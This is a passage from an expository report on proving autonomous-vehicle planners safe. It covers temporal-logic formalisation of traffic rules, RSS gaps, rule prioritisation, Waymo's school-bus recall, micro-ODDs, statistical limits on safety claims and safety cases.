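Nyberg and colleagues suggest that phantoms could also relax the assumption of perfect perception, if the planner treated the outer part of the visible area as hidden. Suppose fog makes detection reliable only up to 20 metres. The planner would place its phantoms at that distance, and the car in the simulation would have to slow to about 13 metres per second. A stationary vehicle that the sensors missed at 25 metres would no longer void the guarantee, because the planner would have allowed for one at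 20 metres. An object missed at 10 metres would still void it, and only sampling can show how often that happens.

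## Can a planner obey every proved constraint and still cause harm?

A proof shows that a planner satisfies its specification, but the people who write the specification may leave out a constraint or state the wrong one. The planner can then cause harm even if the model is accurate and the car perceives everything correctly. A constraint against collisions is not enough, because a car can run a red light, block an ambulance or drive past children boarding a school bus without touching anybody. Researchers therefore try to write traffic law in languages that verification tools can read.

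### From a paragraph of law to a formula

German law requires drivers to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop if it brakes suddenly. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues translated this rule and eight other motorway rules into logical formulas in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*. They drew on the German Road Traffic Regulation, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. They first restated each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could check it.

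The restated distance rule has an exception. If another vehicle cuts in and leaves too little room, the ego vehicle has a time t_c to restore the safe distance. In metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to ordinary temporal logic, the rule becomes

G( in_same_lane(ego, o) ∧ in_front_of(ego, o) ∧ ¬O[0, t_c]( cut_in(o, ego) ∧ P(¬cut_in(o, ego)) ) → keeps_safe_distance(ego, o) )

where o is any other vehicle.

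| Part of the formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G( … ) | at every moment |
| in_same_lane ∧ in_front_of | if o is ahead of the ego vehicle in its lane |
| cut_in ∧ P(¬cut_in) | o is cutting in now but was not a moment ago, so the cut-in has just begun |
| ¬O[0, t_c]( … ) | and no cut-in by o began within the last t_c seconds |
| → keeps_safe_distance | then the ego vehicle keeps the safe distance |

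Maierhofer and colleagues set t_c to 3 seconds. They calculate the safe distance with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 metres per second squared for the ego vehicle and 10.5 for the vehicle ahead. Two cars travelling at 30 metres per second then need a gap of

30²/(2·10) − 30²/(2·10.5) + 30·0.3 ≈ 11 metres.

Suppose a car cuts in 5 metres ahead of the ego vehicle at the same speed, and the ego vehicle brakes at only 2 metres per second squared. After one second, the gap has grown to 6 metres, and the required gap has fallen to 4.7 metres because the ego vehicle is slower. The ego vehicle has therefore restored the safe distance with two seconds to spare.

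The exception covers only cut-ins by other vehicles. If the ego vehicle changes lanes, it needs the safe distance as soon as it touches the new lane. But the formula sets no distance during the three seconds after another vehicle cuts in. A planner that accelerated into that vehicle during those three seconds would still satisfy the formula, so the specification needs a separate constraint against collisions.

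The formula matters as much as the numbers in it. The RSS example required 83 metres at the same speeds. *MakSafe* (2026), a framework for checking compliance with road safety rules, demonstrates its method with a rule that a collision must be more than two seconds away at current speeds. When both cars travel at the same speed, any gap satisfies that rule.

### Words without a number

Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, describe traffic rules as fuzzy and poorly defined. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that laws are usually imprecise because courts must be able to decide cases with little evidence. An automated car records its surroundings, so it could be held to exact limits, but somebody has to choose them. These are some of the limits the group used:

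| Wording of the rule | Limit in the formula |
|---|---|
| braking abruptly without reason | harder than 2 m/s² with nobody ahead |
| driving so slowly that it impedes traffic | 54 km/h or more below the speed that other limits allow |
| passing slow traffic on the right at only slightly higher speed | less than 20 km/h faster |
| congestion | at least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |

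Other formalisations, such as the one in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022), do not specify how large a safe gap must be. That paper translates two British rules for junctions and models the time a car needs to check for a safe gap.

The German distance rule is harder to formalize because the gap need only "generally" be large enough. A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) uses two formulas. If the strict one is true, the driver has certainly obeyed the rule, and if the other is true, the driver has certainly broken it. Some cases satisfy neither formula, and the law alone does not settle them. A planner could be required to satisfy the strict formula, while a monitor that reports offences could use the other.

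"Reasonable" is hard to formalize for a different reason. To apply the word, a judge must weigh the circumstances of a case, including circumstances that lawmakers did not foresee. A formula gives an answer in those cases too, but nobody has considered whether that answer is right.

### Gaps in the RSS rules

RSS replaces much of this wording with distance formulas, but its five rules are still written in ordinary language. *Algorithmic Ethics* sets the formulas aside and uses deontic logic to work out what the rules oblige a car to do.

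The first rule, not to hit the car ahead, has two possible readings. It may require the car to ensure that no collision happens, or it may only forbid the car from making a collision certain. If the outcome also depends on other drivers, there may be no action that guarantees avoiding a collision. The car then cannot comply with the first reading, while the second allows any action that leaves some chance of avoiding the crash. When one car follows another, the safe-distance formula resolves the ambiguity, because a car that keeps the distance can guarantee that it won't hit the one ahead.

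The third rule is that right of way is given, not taken. Four cars at a crossroads could obey it by waiting forever, so the paper adds a duty on the whole group to let somebody go. The ban on taking right of way is also hard to translate into logic. One plausible version requires a car either not to proceed or to ensure that everybody else gives way. If the car is sliding on a wet road and cannot stop, it can satisfy this version only by forcing everyone else to yield, which then becomes its duty. The paper therefore adopts a weaker duty, not to proceed unless the car has been granted the right of way. It leaves out the fourth and fifth rules, on limited visibility and evasive action, as too vague to formalise.

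The paper's most serious objection is that RSS checks road users in pairs. A car that brakes repeatedly for no reason may make the driver behind do the same, until a third car hits the second. RSS doesn't hold the first car responsible for a crash between the other two. In the logic, failing to refrain from something is equivalent to doing it, so the paper concludes that RSS allows a car to facilitate such crashes.

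However, the formal argument covers only crashes that the first car's action makes inevitable. In the braking example, the third driver could have kept a safe distance, and RSS would blame that driver. But the example still shows that a constraint is missing, because the first car can satisfy the distance rules while making a crash behind it more likely, as long as it never brakes harder than the assumed limit.

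### When two rules conflict

Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the ego vehicle's lane, and a solid line separates the lane from oncoming traffic. The planner cannot get past without crossing the line, so if every rule is a hard constraint, the car waits until somebody removes the lorry. In an emergency, a hard constraint could cause a crash, because leaving the lane may be the only way to avoid one.

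The main remedy is a rulebook, which ranks the rules by importance. Mehdipour and colleagues trace this framework to work by Censi and others in 2019. With a complete ranking, the planner compares two trajectories by finding the most important rule on which they differ, and chooses the one that violates it less. The lorry leaves three options:

| Trajectory | Clearance from pedestrians | Solid line | Progress |
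|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past close to people on the pavement | violated | respected | achieved |
| Cross the line while the oncoming lane is empty | respected | violated | achieved |
| Wait behind the lorry | respected | respected | not achieved |

If the rules are ranked in the order of the columns, the car waits. If progress ranks above the solid line, the car crosses it, but it would also cross one to save a few seconds behind a cyclist. To avoid both results, the specification needs another number, such as how long the car must wait before progress takes priority.

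Ranking the rules also weakens the guarantee. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a pass-or-fail test in which a trajectory fails if some other trajectory would have violated only less important rules. A planner that always passes may still break the law, but only when every alternative would violate something at least as important. Constraints that the planner never relaxes, such as avoiding collisions, can keep their original guarantee. *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia, 2021) gives the example of a car that ends an emergency manoeuvre in a no-parking zone because it could not otherwise satisfy a critical safety constraint.

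A runtime checker can apply the same priorities. In *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025), a large language model proposes a ranked list of manoeuvres, such as slowing down in the present lane. For each proposal, the checker computes which states the car could reach while carrying out the manoeuvre and obeying formalised traffic rules. It rejects the proposal if there are no such states, and if it rejects every proposal, the car follows a fail-safe trajectory. Lin and colleagues claim provable safety, but compliance with traffic law only "where possible".

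The reachable set is an over-approximation, so an empty set proves that no compliant trajectory exists. If the set isn't empty, the trajectory planner still has to look for a compliant trajectory, which may not exist.

### Waymo and the stopped school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 automated cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, attributes this to a conflict between two aims. The cars had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but they were also designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. When the software calculated that a car might be in the way, it moved the car on before the bus had switched off its signals.

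Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions connected with its robotaxis passing stopped school buses. But a lawyer for the Austin school district wrote that one car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026).

The recall shows what a proof limited to collision avoidance would leave out. The recall report does not mention formal verification, so this isn't a case of a proof failing. Waymo points out that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing the buses. A collision-avoidance theorem would therefore allow the manoeuvre, provided that the car could stop for any child who moved within the assumed limits. The law is stricter because children might not stay within those limits.

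The missing constraint could be written as

G( signals_active(b) → ¬starts_passing(ego, b) )

which means that the ego vehicle never starts to pass a school bus b while its signals are active. It would need an exception for signals that come on when the car is already too close to stop. It would also have to rank above the aim of not obstructing the bus. Waymo's remedy made that change in priority.

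The constraint would not have prevented every incident. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. No crash occurred, and five other vehicles passed the same bus. A planner that relied on the assistant's answer would have satisfied the formula in its internal model of the world. To prevent the error, the specification would also have to limit when a remote answer may override what the car's sensors detect.

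### Can people correct a written specification?

A written specification has one clear advantage over the weights of a neural network, because people can read it, argue about it and change it. The deontic analysis found its gaps in RSS without any driving. Maierhofer and colleagues publish their rules online and invite other lawyers and developers to contribute theirs. People can also debate how rules are ranked. Mehdipour and colleagues describe a project that asked members of the public to judge 92 traffic scenarios and used their judgements to compare a rulebook with machine-learned models.

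Waymo's recall supports part of this argument. The first known incident happened on 22 September 2025. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and by 17 November they had updated every affected car with a correction that the company could describe in one sentence.

But reading the rules might not have revealed the problem beforehand. The features for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles had existed earlier without causing this behaviour. It appeared only after Waymo changed how the software predicted other road users' actions, which made the software classify its own car as obstructing a bus more often. A formal tool could have searched for situations where the two aims conflict, but only if both were written down and the model included school buses.

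Correcting one fault also does not show that nothing else is wrong. In November 2026, the regulator opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the remedy had worked. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), most of the incidents the regulator had identified happened after the update was complete. The query is not a finding of a defect, and Waymo reports no citations since March. The later incidents may also have different causes, as the mistaken answer in Austin shows.

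Comparing formulas with recorded traffic can reveal some mistakes. Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles. Only 63% kept the required distance, and 37% obeyed all the rules tested. Every vehicle obeyed the rules on stopping, reversing and emergency lanes, but the recordings contained no situations that would test those rules.

Lawyers could find other errors, but they have rarely helped formalise traffic law. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff reviewed earlier formalisations and found only two that took account of court decisions and lawyers' feedback. Developers also have to repeat some of the proof after each correction. A planner verified only against collisions would need a new proof for the school bus constraint, and possibly another if the constraint's rank later changed.

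## Does a proof over every modelled situation cover all driving?

Even a specification with nothing missing applies only to the situations in the model. A developer who claims that a planner is safe "in every situation" may mean any of three things:

| The constraint holds in ... | What the claim requires |
|---|---|
| every state of the model | a sound proof |
| every situation in the ODD | the same, and a model that contains everything the ODD allows |
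| all driving | the same, and a car that stays safe whenever it leaves the ODD |

The motorway model used by König and colleagues had three straight lanes. A slip road fits an ODD of "motorways in dry weather" but has no counterpart in that model, so a proof about the model doesn't cover it. Engineers can add slip roads to the model or exclude them from the ODD. Excluding more makes the proof easier, but the car then reaches the edge of its ODD more often. Checking that nothing is missing is hard because even ten conditions with five possible values each give almost 10 million combinations.

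No car on sale or in service needs a proof about all driving. A vehicle that could drive itself under all conditions would be at Level 5 on the automation scale of SAE International, an engineering association. No such vehicle exists yet, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary of research by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). Robotaxis are at Level 4, which means that they need no human supervision under certain conditions.

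But weather and accidents can force any car out of its ODD. Koopman and colleagues assign everything outside to "defensive" regions, where the car stays as safe as it can, usually by stopping. Suppose the ODD guarantees braking of at least 4 metres per second squared, and a cloudburst reduces this to 3. The rear car in the RSS example is 83 metres behind, but at its present speed of 30 metres per second it now needs 125 metres. It can become safe again by slowing to 26 metres per second, which takes two seconds of gentle braking. It has no guarantee until it has detected the change and finished slowing.

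### One proof for each set of conditions

A single proof for a large ODD has to assume the worst conditions anywhere in it. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the ODD into micro-ODDs, each with narrow limits on the road, the weather and the vehicles. Engineers prove safety separately for each one, and the car switches between them as conditions change.

The table applies the RSS formula to two cars at 30 metres per second. The response time and acceleration are the same as before, and the front car brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared.

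| Micro-ODD | Weakest braking of the rear car | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road, brakes recently tested | 7 m/s² | 30 m |
| Dry road | 4 m/s² | 83 m |
| Wet road | 3 m/s² | 125 m |
| Ice | 1 m/s² | 455 m |

Each gap comes with a proof that contains no probabilities. Koopman and colleagues deliberately keep statistical distributions out of the RSS formulas, because including them could destroy much of the benefit of having a proof. All the uncertainty is about whether the real conditions lie within the limits of the micro-ODD that the car has selected.

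If the car wrongly selects the top row when it can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it may hit the car in front at a relative speed of 58 km/h. With the gap in the second row, it would have stopped in time. A narrower micro-ODD lets the car follow more closely but leaves less room for a selection error, so it is useful only if the car can reliably tell when it applies.

The car can switch micro-ODDs before it has direct evidence of a hazard. If the temperature is below freezing and it has recently rained, the car can select a micro-ODD that includes scattered ice before it detects any. If a World Cup match has just ended, it can allow for more hidden pedestrians near the stadium. Koopman and colleagues suggest combining such clues by Bayesian reasoning, which updates a prior estimate of the risk with new evidence, but they leave the mathematics of switching to future work. That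 work would also need to cover the moment of the switch, because a gap that was safe under the old limits may be too short under the new ones.

The scheme also lets developers start by limiting the car to less than 20 km/h in a wide variety of conditions, then permit higher speeds as they verify more micro-ODDs. Engineers can also test each micro-ODD physically by reproducing its calculated worst case on a track.

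With micro-ODDs, developers can measure how often the car selects the wrong one, and the result determines how far the proofs can be relied on. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this approach may look like it only moves uncertainty from one place to another.

### How a rare failure limits the claim

Let H be the event that the car is involved in some harm during an hour of driving, and A the event that all the assumptions of the proof hold during that hour. Harm occurs either when an assumption has failed or when all of them hold:

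P(H) = P(H and not A) + P(H and A)

An hour with both harm and a failed assumption cannot be more likely than an hour with a failed assumption, so

P(H) ≤ P(not A) + P(H and A)

If the proof covers this kind of harm, P(H and A) is zero, so the probability of harm is at most the probability that an assumption fails.

If the car selects the wrong micro-ODD once in 10⁵ hours and every other assumption always holds, the proof establishes only that harm occurs at most once in 10⁵ hours. A more elaborate proof would not lower that limit. It is ten times the rate of fatal accidents that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give for human drivers, which is one in 10⁶ hours, and 10,000 times their target of one in 10⁹.

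The true rate of fatal crashes may be much lower, because most wrong selections happen when nobody is braking hard. If one in 1,000 wrong selections leads to a fatal crash, the rate is one fatal crash per 10⁸ hours. But the theorem doesn't apply once an assumption has failed, so the factor of 1,000 has to be estimated from tests, simulations or recordings.

The limit gets worse when the proof depends on several assumptions. If ten assumptions each fail once in 10⁵ hours, the proof can establish no better than one harmful event in 10⁴ hours. To meet the target of one in 10⁹ through the proof alone, each of the ten could fail at most once in 10¹⁰ hours. Some assumptions have little to do with software. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of the most serious crashes involving Waymo's cars over several months, and the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

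Assumptions about other people fail far more often, as the recordings of merging vehicles showed. If somebody breaks an assumption in most hours of driving, P(not A) is close to one and the bound is useless for crashes in general. Theorems about legal safety avoid this problem by not counting a crash as harm if it follows somebody else's violation, although such crashes still injure people.

The other term, P(H and A), is zero only for harms in the specification. A proof about collisions, for example, does not change its value for the harm of driving past a stopped school bus.

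### What crash records can establish

Developers can also estimate P(H) directly, by driving and counting. If harm occurs with probability p in each hour, the chance of driving n hours without any is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

We can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p only if this chance is at most 5%, which requires n to be at least about 3/p.

| Rate to be supported | Hours without an event | Miles at 30 mph |
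|---|---|---|
| one in 10⁵ hours | 300,000 | 9 million |
| one in 10⁶ hours | 3 million | 90 million |
| one in 10⁹ hours | 3 billion | 90 billion |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a third of these distances, which gives 30 million miles to match human drivers and the 30 billion mentioned earlier for their own target. They prove that even then, a car with an accident rate of exactly p per hour has at least a 13.5% chance of driving 1/p hours without an accident. For small p, the chance is about 37%. They conclude that validating a planner statistically is infeasible.

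They also don't think that simulation can replace the missing test miles. A simulator that accurately reproduces one planner's accident rate may still be wrong about the next planner's. If the new planner very occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not include their reaction, because the old planner never provoked it.

Robotaxi companies now have enough data to test the claim of infeasibility. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same five areas, adjusting for where in each area the cars drive.

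| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The claim that comparing crash rates is infeasible has turned out to be wrong for injuries. Human drivers would have been in about 57 crashes with serious injuries or deaths over this distance, and Waymo's cars were in 55 fewer. Such crashes are common enough to compare without billions of miles of driving.

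For very low fatality rates, the claim still holds. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare fatal crashes separately. At 30 mph, 271.3 million miles take about 9 million hours. Even with no fatal crashes, that record would support only an upper limit of one in 3 million hours, more than 300 times the target rate. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between its last two reports, which run through March and June. At that pace, driving 30 billion miles would take 150 years.

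The earlier objection that testing has to start again after every change to the planner also remains. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, and argues that researchers have long grouped versions of other safety systems, such as automatic emergency braking, in the same way. The combined record is good evidence about the cars Waymo has already put on the road, and some evidence that its development process works. It is much weaker evidence about a version released last week. The change that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses caused no known collisions, so crash statistics would not have revealed the problem.

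The company's figures have some independent support. IIHS examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. It counted 64 such crashes for Waymo's driverless cars in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers. By city, the rate ranged from 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix to 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

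These results apply to the places and conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, in cities without appreciable snowfall, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports Koopman's criticism that aggregate safety figures can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases and minor incidents. A proof can cover braking on ice that no car in the fleet has encountered, provided the limits it assumes are right, while the crash record includes harm from failed assumptions that nobody had thought to write down.

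Waymo's comparison with human drivers also includes every crash, whoever was at fault. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. A proof of legal safety would rule out only the rear-end crashes in which the automated car was behind, and Waymo's figures do not separate these from the ones in which its car was in front.

### Can anyone prove safety in an open world?

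RSS has become a test case in a wider argument about whether developers can prove AI systems safe in the physical world. For cars, supporters of such proofs would start with verified low-level software, add measured failure rates for sensors and brakes, and place a simple verified checker between the neural network and the controls. They claim that if the checker enforces RSS and the assumptions hold, the car will not cause a crash, though it could still be involved in one.

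One objection is that nobody can prove safety in an open world, where things appear that the developers never considered. A cautious planner needs an estimate of how uncertain its perception is. Engineers can measure this uncertainty for familiar objects, but for a new kind of electric scooter or a kangaroo, the car would first have to detect that the object is unfamiliar. Methods for doing this depend on the network representing unfamiliar objects differently from familiar ones, and no theorem guarantees that it will. Predicting how road users will behave raises the same problem, because there is no data on how people ride a vehicle that doesn't exist yet.

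Another objection is that RSS describes an oversimplified world. Its theorem holds for cars and pedestrians that follow simple paths within fixed limits. On a real road, the car may misread the lane layout or have to drive around an obstruction where there are no lanes. Critics say the whole difficulty is getting from the simplified model to real roads, which the proof leaves out.

Supporters reply that the RSS paper covers pedestrians and obstructed views, and that engineers already handle slippery roads and worn brakes through ordinary reliability analysis. These replies address some of the examples, but they don't show that the model covers every situation a car can meet.

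Both sides accept that the theorems are conditional and that general safety in an open world cannot be proved. Part of their dispute is about wording, since it is defensible to say that the car will not *cause* accidents but false to say that it will not *have* them. Calling the result "provable safety modulo assumptions" removes that part of the dispute. Researchers can then measure progress by how far they shrink the list of assumptions.

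Supporters and sceptics still disagree about P(not A). Supporters think engineers can estimate it one component at a time, as they do for aircraft. Sceptics reply that the list of components is never complete, so the estimate leaves out the failures that matter most. The supporters are right about brakes and sensor noise, which engineers can test as often as they like. The sceptics have the better argument about unfamiliar objects, because a failure rate measured on known objects doesn't apply to unknown ones. Crash records help a little, because engineers can use them to put an upper limit on the rate of harm from all causes, including unlisted ones. But the number of miles driven restricts how low that limit can be, and the limit holds only while the roads stay much as they were.

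People also disagree about whether the checker would forbid too much useful driving or permit unproved actions. The Munich recordings are evidence that it wouldn't forbid too much on ordinary roads. They don't settle whether it would permit unproved actions, because the proof behind each approval assumed correct perception and law-abiding drivers.

### Where a proof belongs in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The aviation, rail and medical device industries have long used safety cases, according to Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks. Aurora's engineers break a broad safety claim into smaller ones until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Aurora requires both product evidence, such as test results, and process evidence, which shows that people produced those results with enough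 rigour and independent review.

In a safety case for a vehicle that follows RSS, the theorem would support one claim among many:

| Claim | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|
| The planner keeps a safe gap if the assumptions hold | proof |
| The software in the vehicle behaves as the model does | verified translation, code review, tests |
| The vehicle can brake as hard as the proof assumes | track tests, maintenance records |
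| Perception errors stay within their bounds | recorded data, analysis of common causes of failure |
| Other road users rarely exceed the assumed limits | traffic recordings |
| The vehicle notices when it leaves its ODD | simulation, track tests |
| The specification includes the harms that matter | legal review, incident reports |

The proof makes the other rows more precise. Engineers already know that good brakes are desirable, but the proof shows that the brakes must achieve 4 metres per second squared and that a maintenance failure could void the guarantee.

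ISO 26262 covers hardware failures and software bugs, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a vehicle can meet such requirements and still crash because its planner makes a bad decision. ISO 21448 deals with dangers that arise even when nothing has broken. Its draft, as Koopman and colleagues describe it, divides scenarios into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Developers are supposed to enlarge the known safe group, shrink the known unsafe group and search for undiscovered unsafe scenarios. A proof can move a whole range of scenarios into the known safe group at once, but it cannot find scenarios that its model leaves out, so the search still needs road tests and monitoring.

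Regulation can set the value of an assumption without making the assumption true. A developer that assumes vehicles ahead brake at no more than the German limit of 10 metres per second squared has a legal basis for that value, but some modern cars can brake harder. The United Nations threshold for emergency manoeuvres doesn't limit how hard other vehicles may brake.

An outside reviewer can check whether the argument in a safety case holds together. In 2026, Aurora hired the engineering firm Edge Case to review its safety case over three months. Edge Case examined the structure of the whole argument but only a sample of the claims, which it selected itself. It compared them with UL 4600, ISO 26262 and safety elements published by NHTSA, and concluded that the safety case was well structured, largely in line with industry practice and actively maintained. According to *Third-party audit endorses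 Aurora’s autonomous trucking safety case*, the evidence in such a case includes engineering analyses, simulations, track tests and road data.

These findings concern the quality of the argument and don't establish a crash rate. Sampling can also miss poorly supported claims. If a safety case contained 1,000 claims and ten lacked good evidence, a random sample of 100 would miss all ten about a third of the time. The reviewer was also not fully independent, because Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, sits on Edge Case's board. Edge Case says he has no part in selecting projects or influencing reports.

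Waymo had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its safety case and remote assistance programmes, and announced the results in November 2025 (Waymo, 2025). Two months later, a Waymo remote assistant gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin. An audit can find that a programme's procedures are sound, but people following them still make mistakes.

A safety case therefore has to change as evidence comes in. Every quarter, Aurora presents the status of its safety cases, including their assumptions, dependencies and limitations, to an internal safety board. Waymo uses its safety case and related procedures to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, then uses the crash record to check whether those procedures worked.

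Outsiders can make the same check only for Waymo. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, but not how many miles the vehicles drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. According to IIHS, other companies do not, so nobody outside them can calculate how often their vehicles crash. IIHS's president, David Harkey, thinks the current system is inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars.
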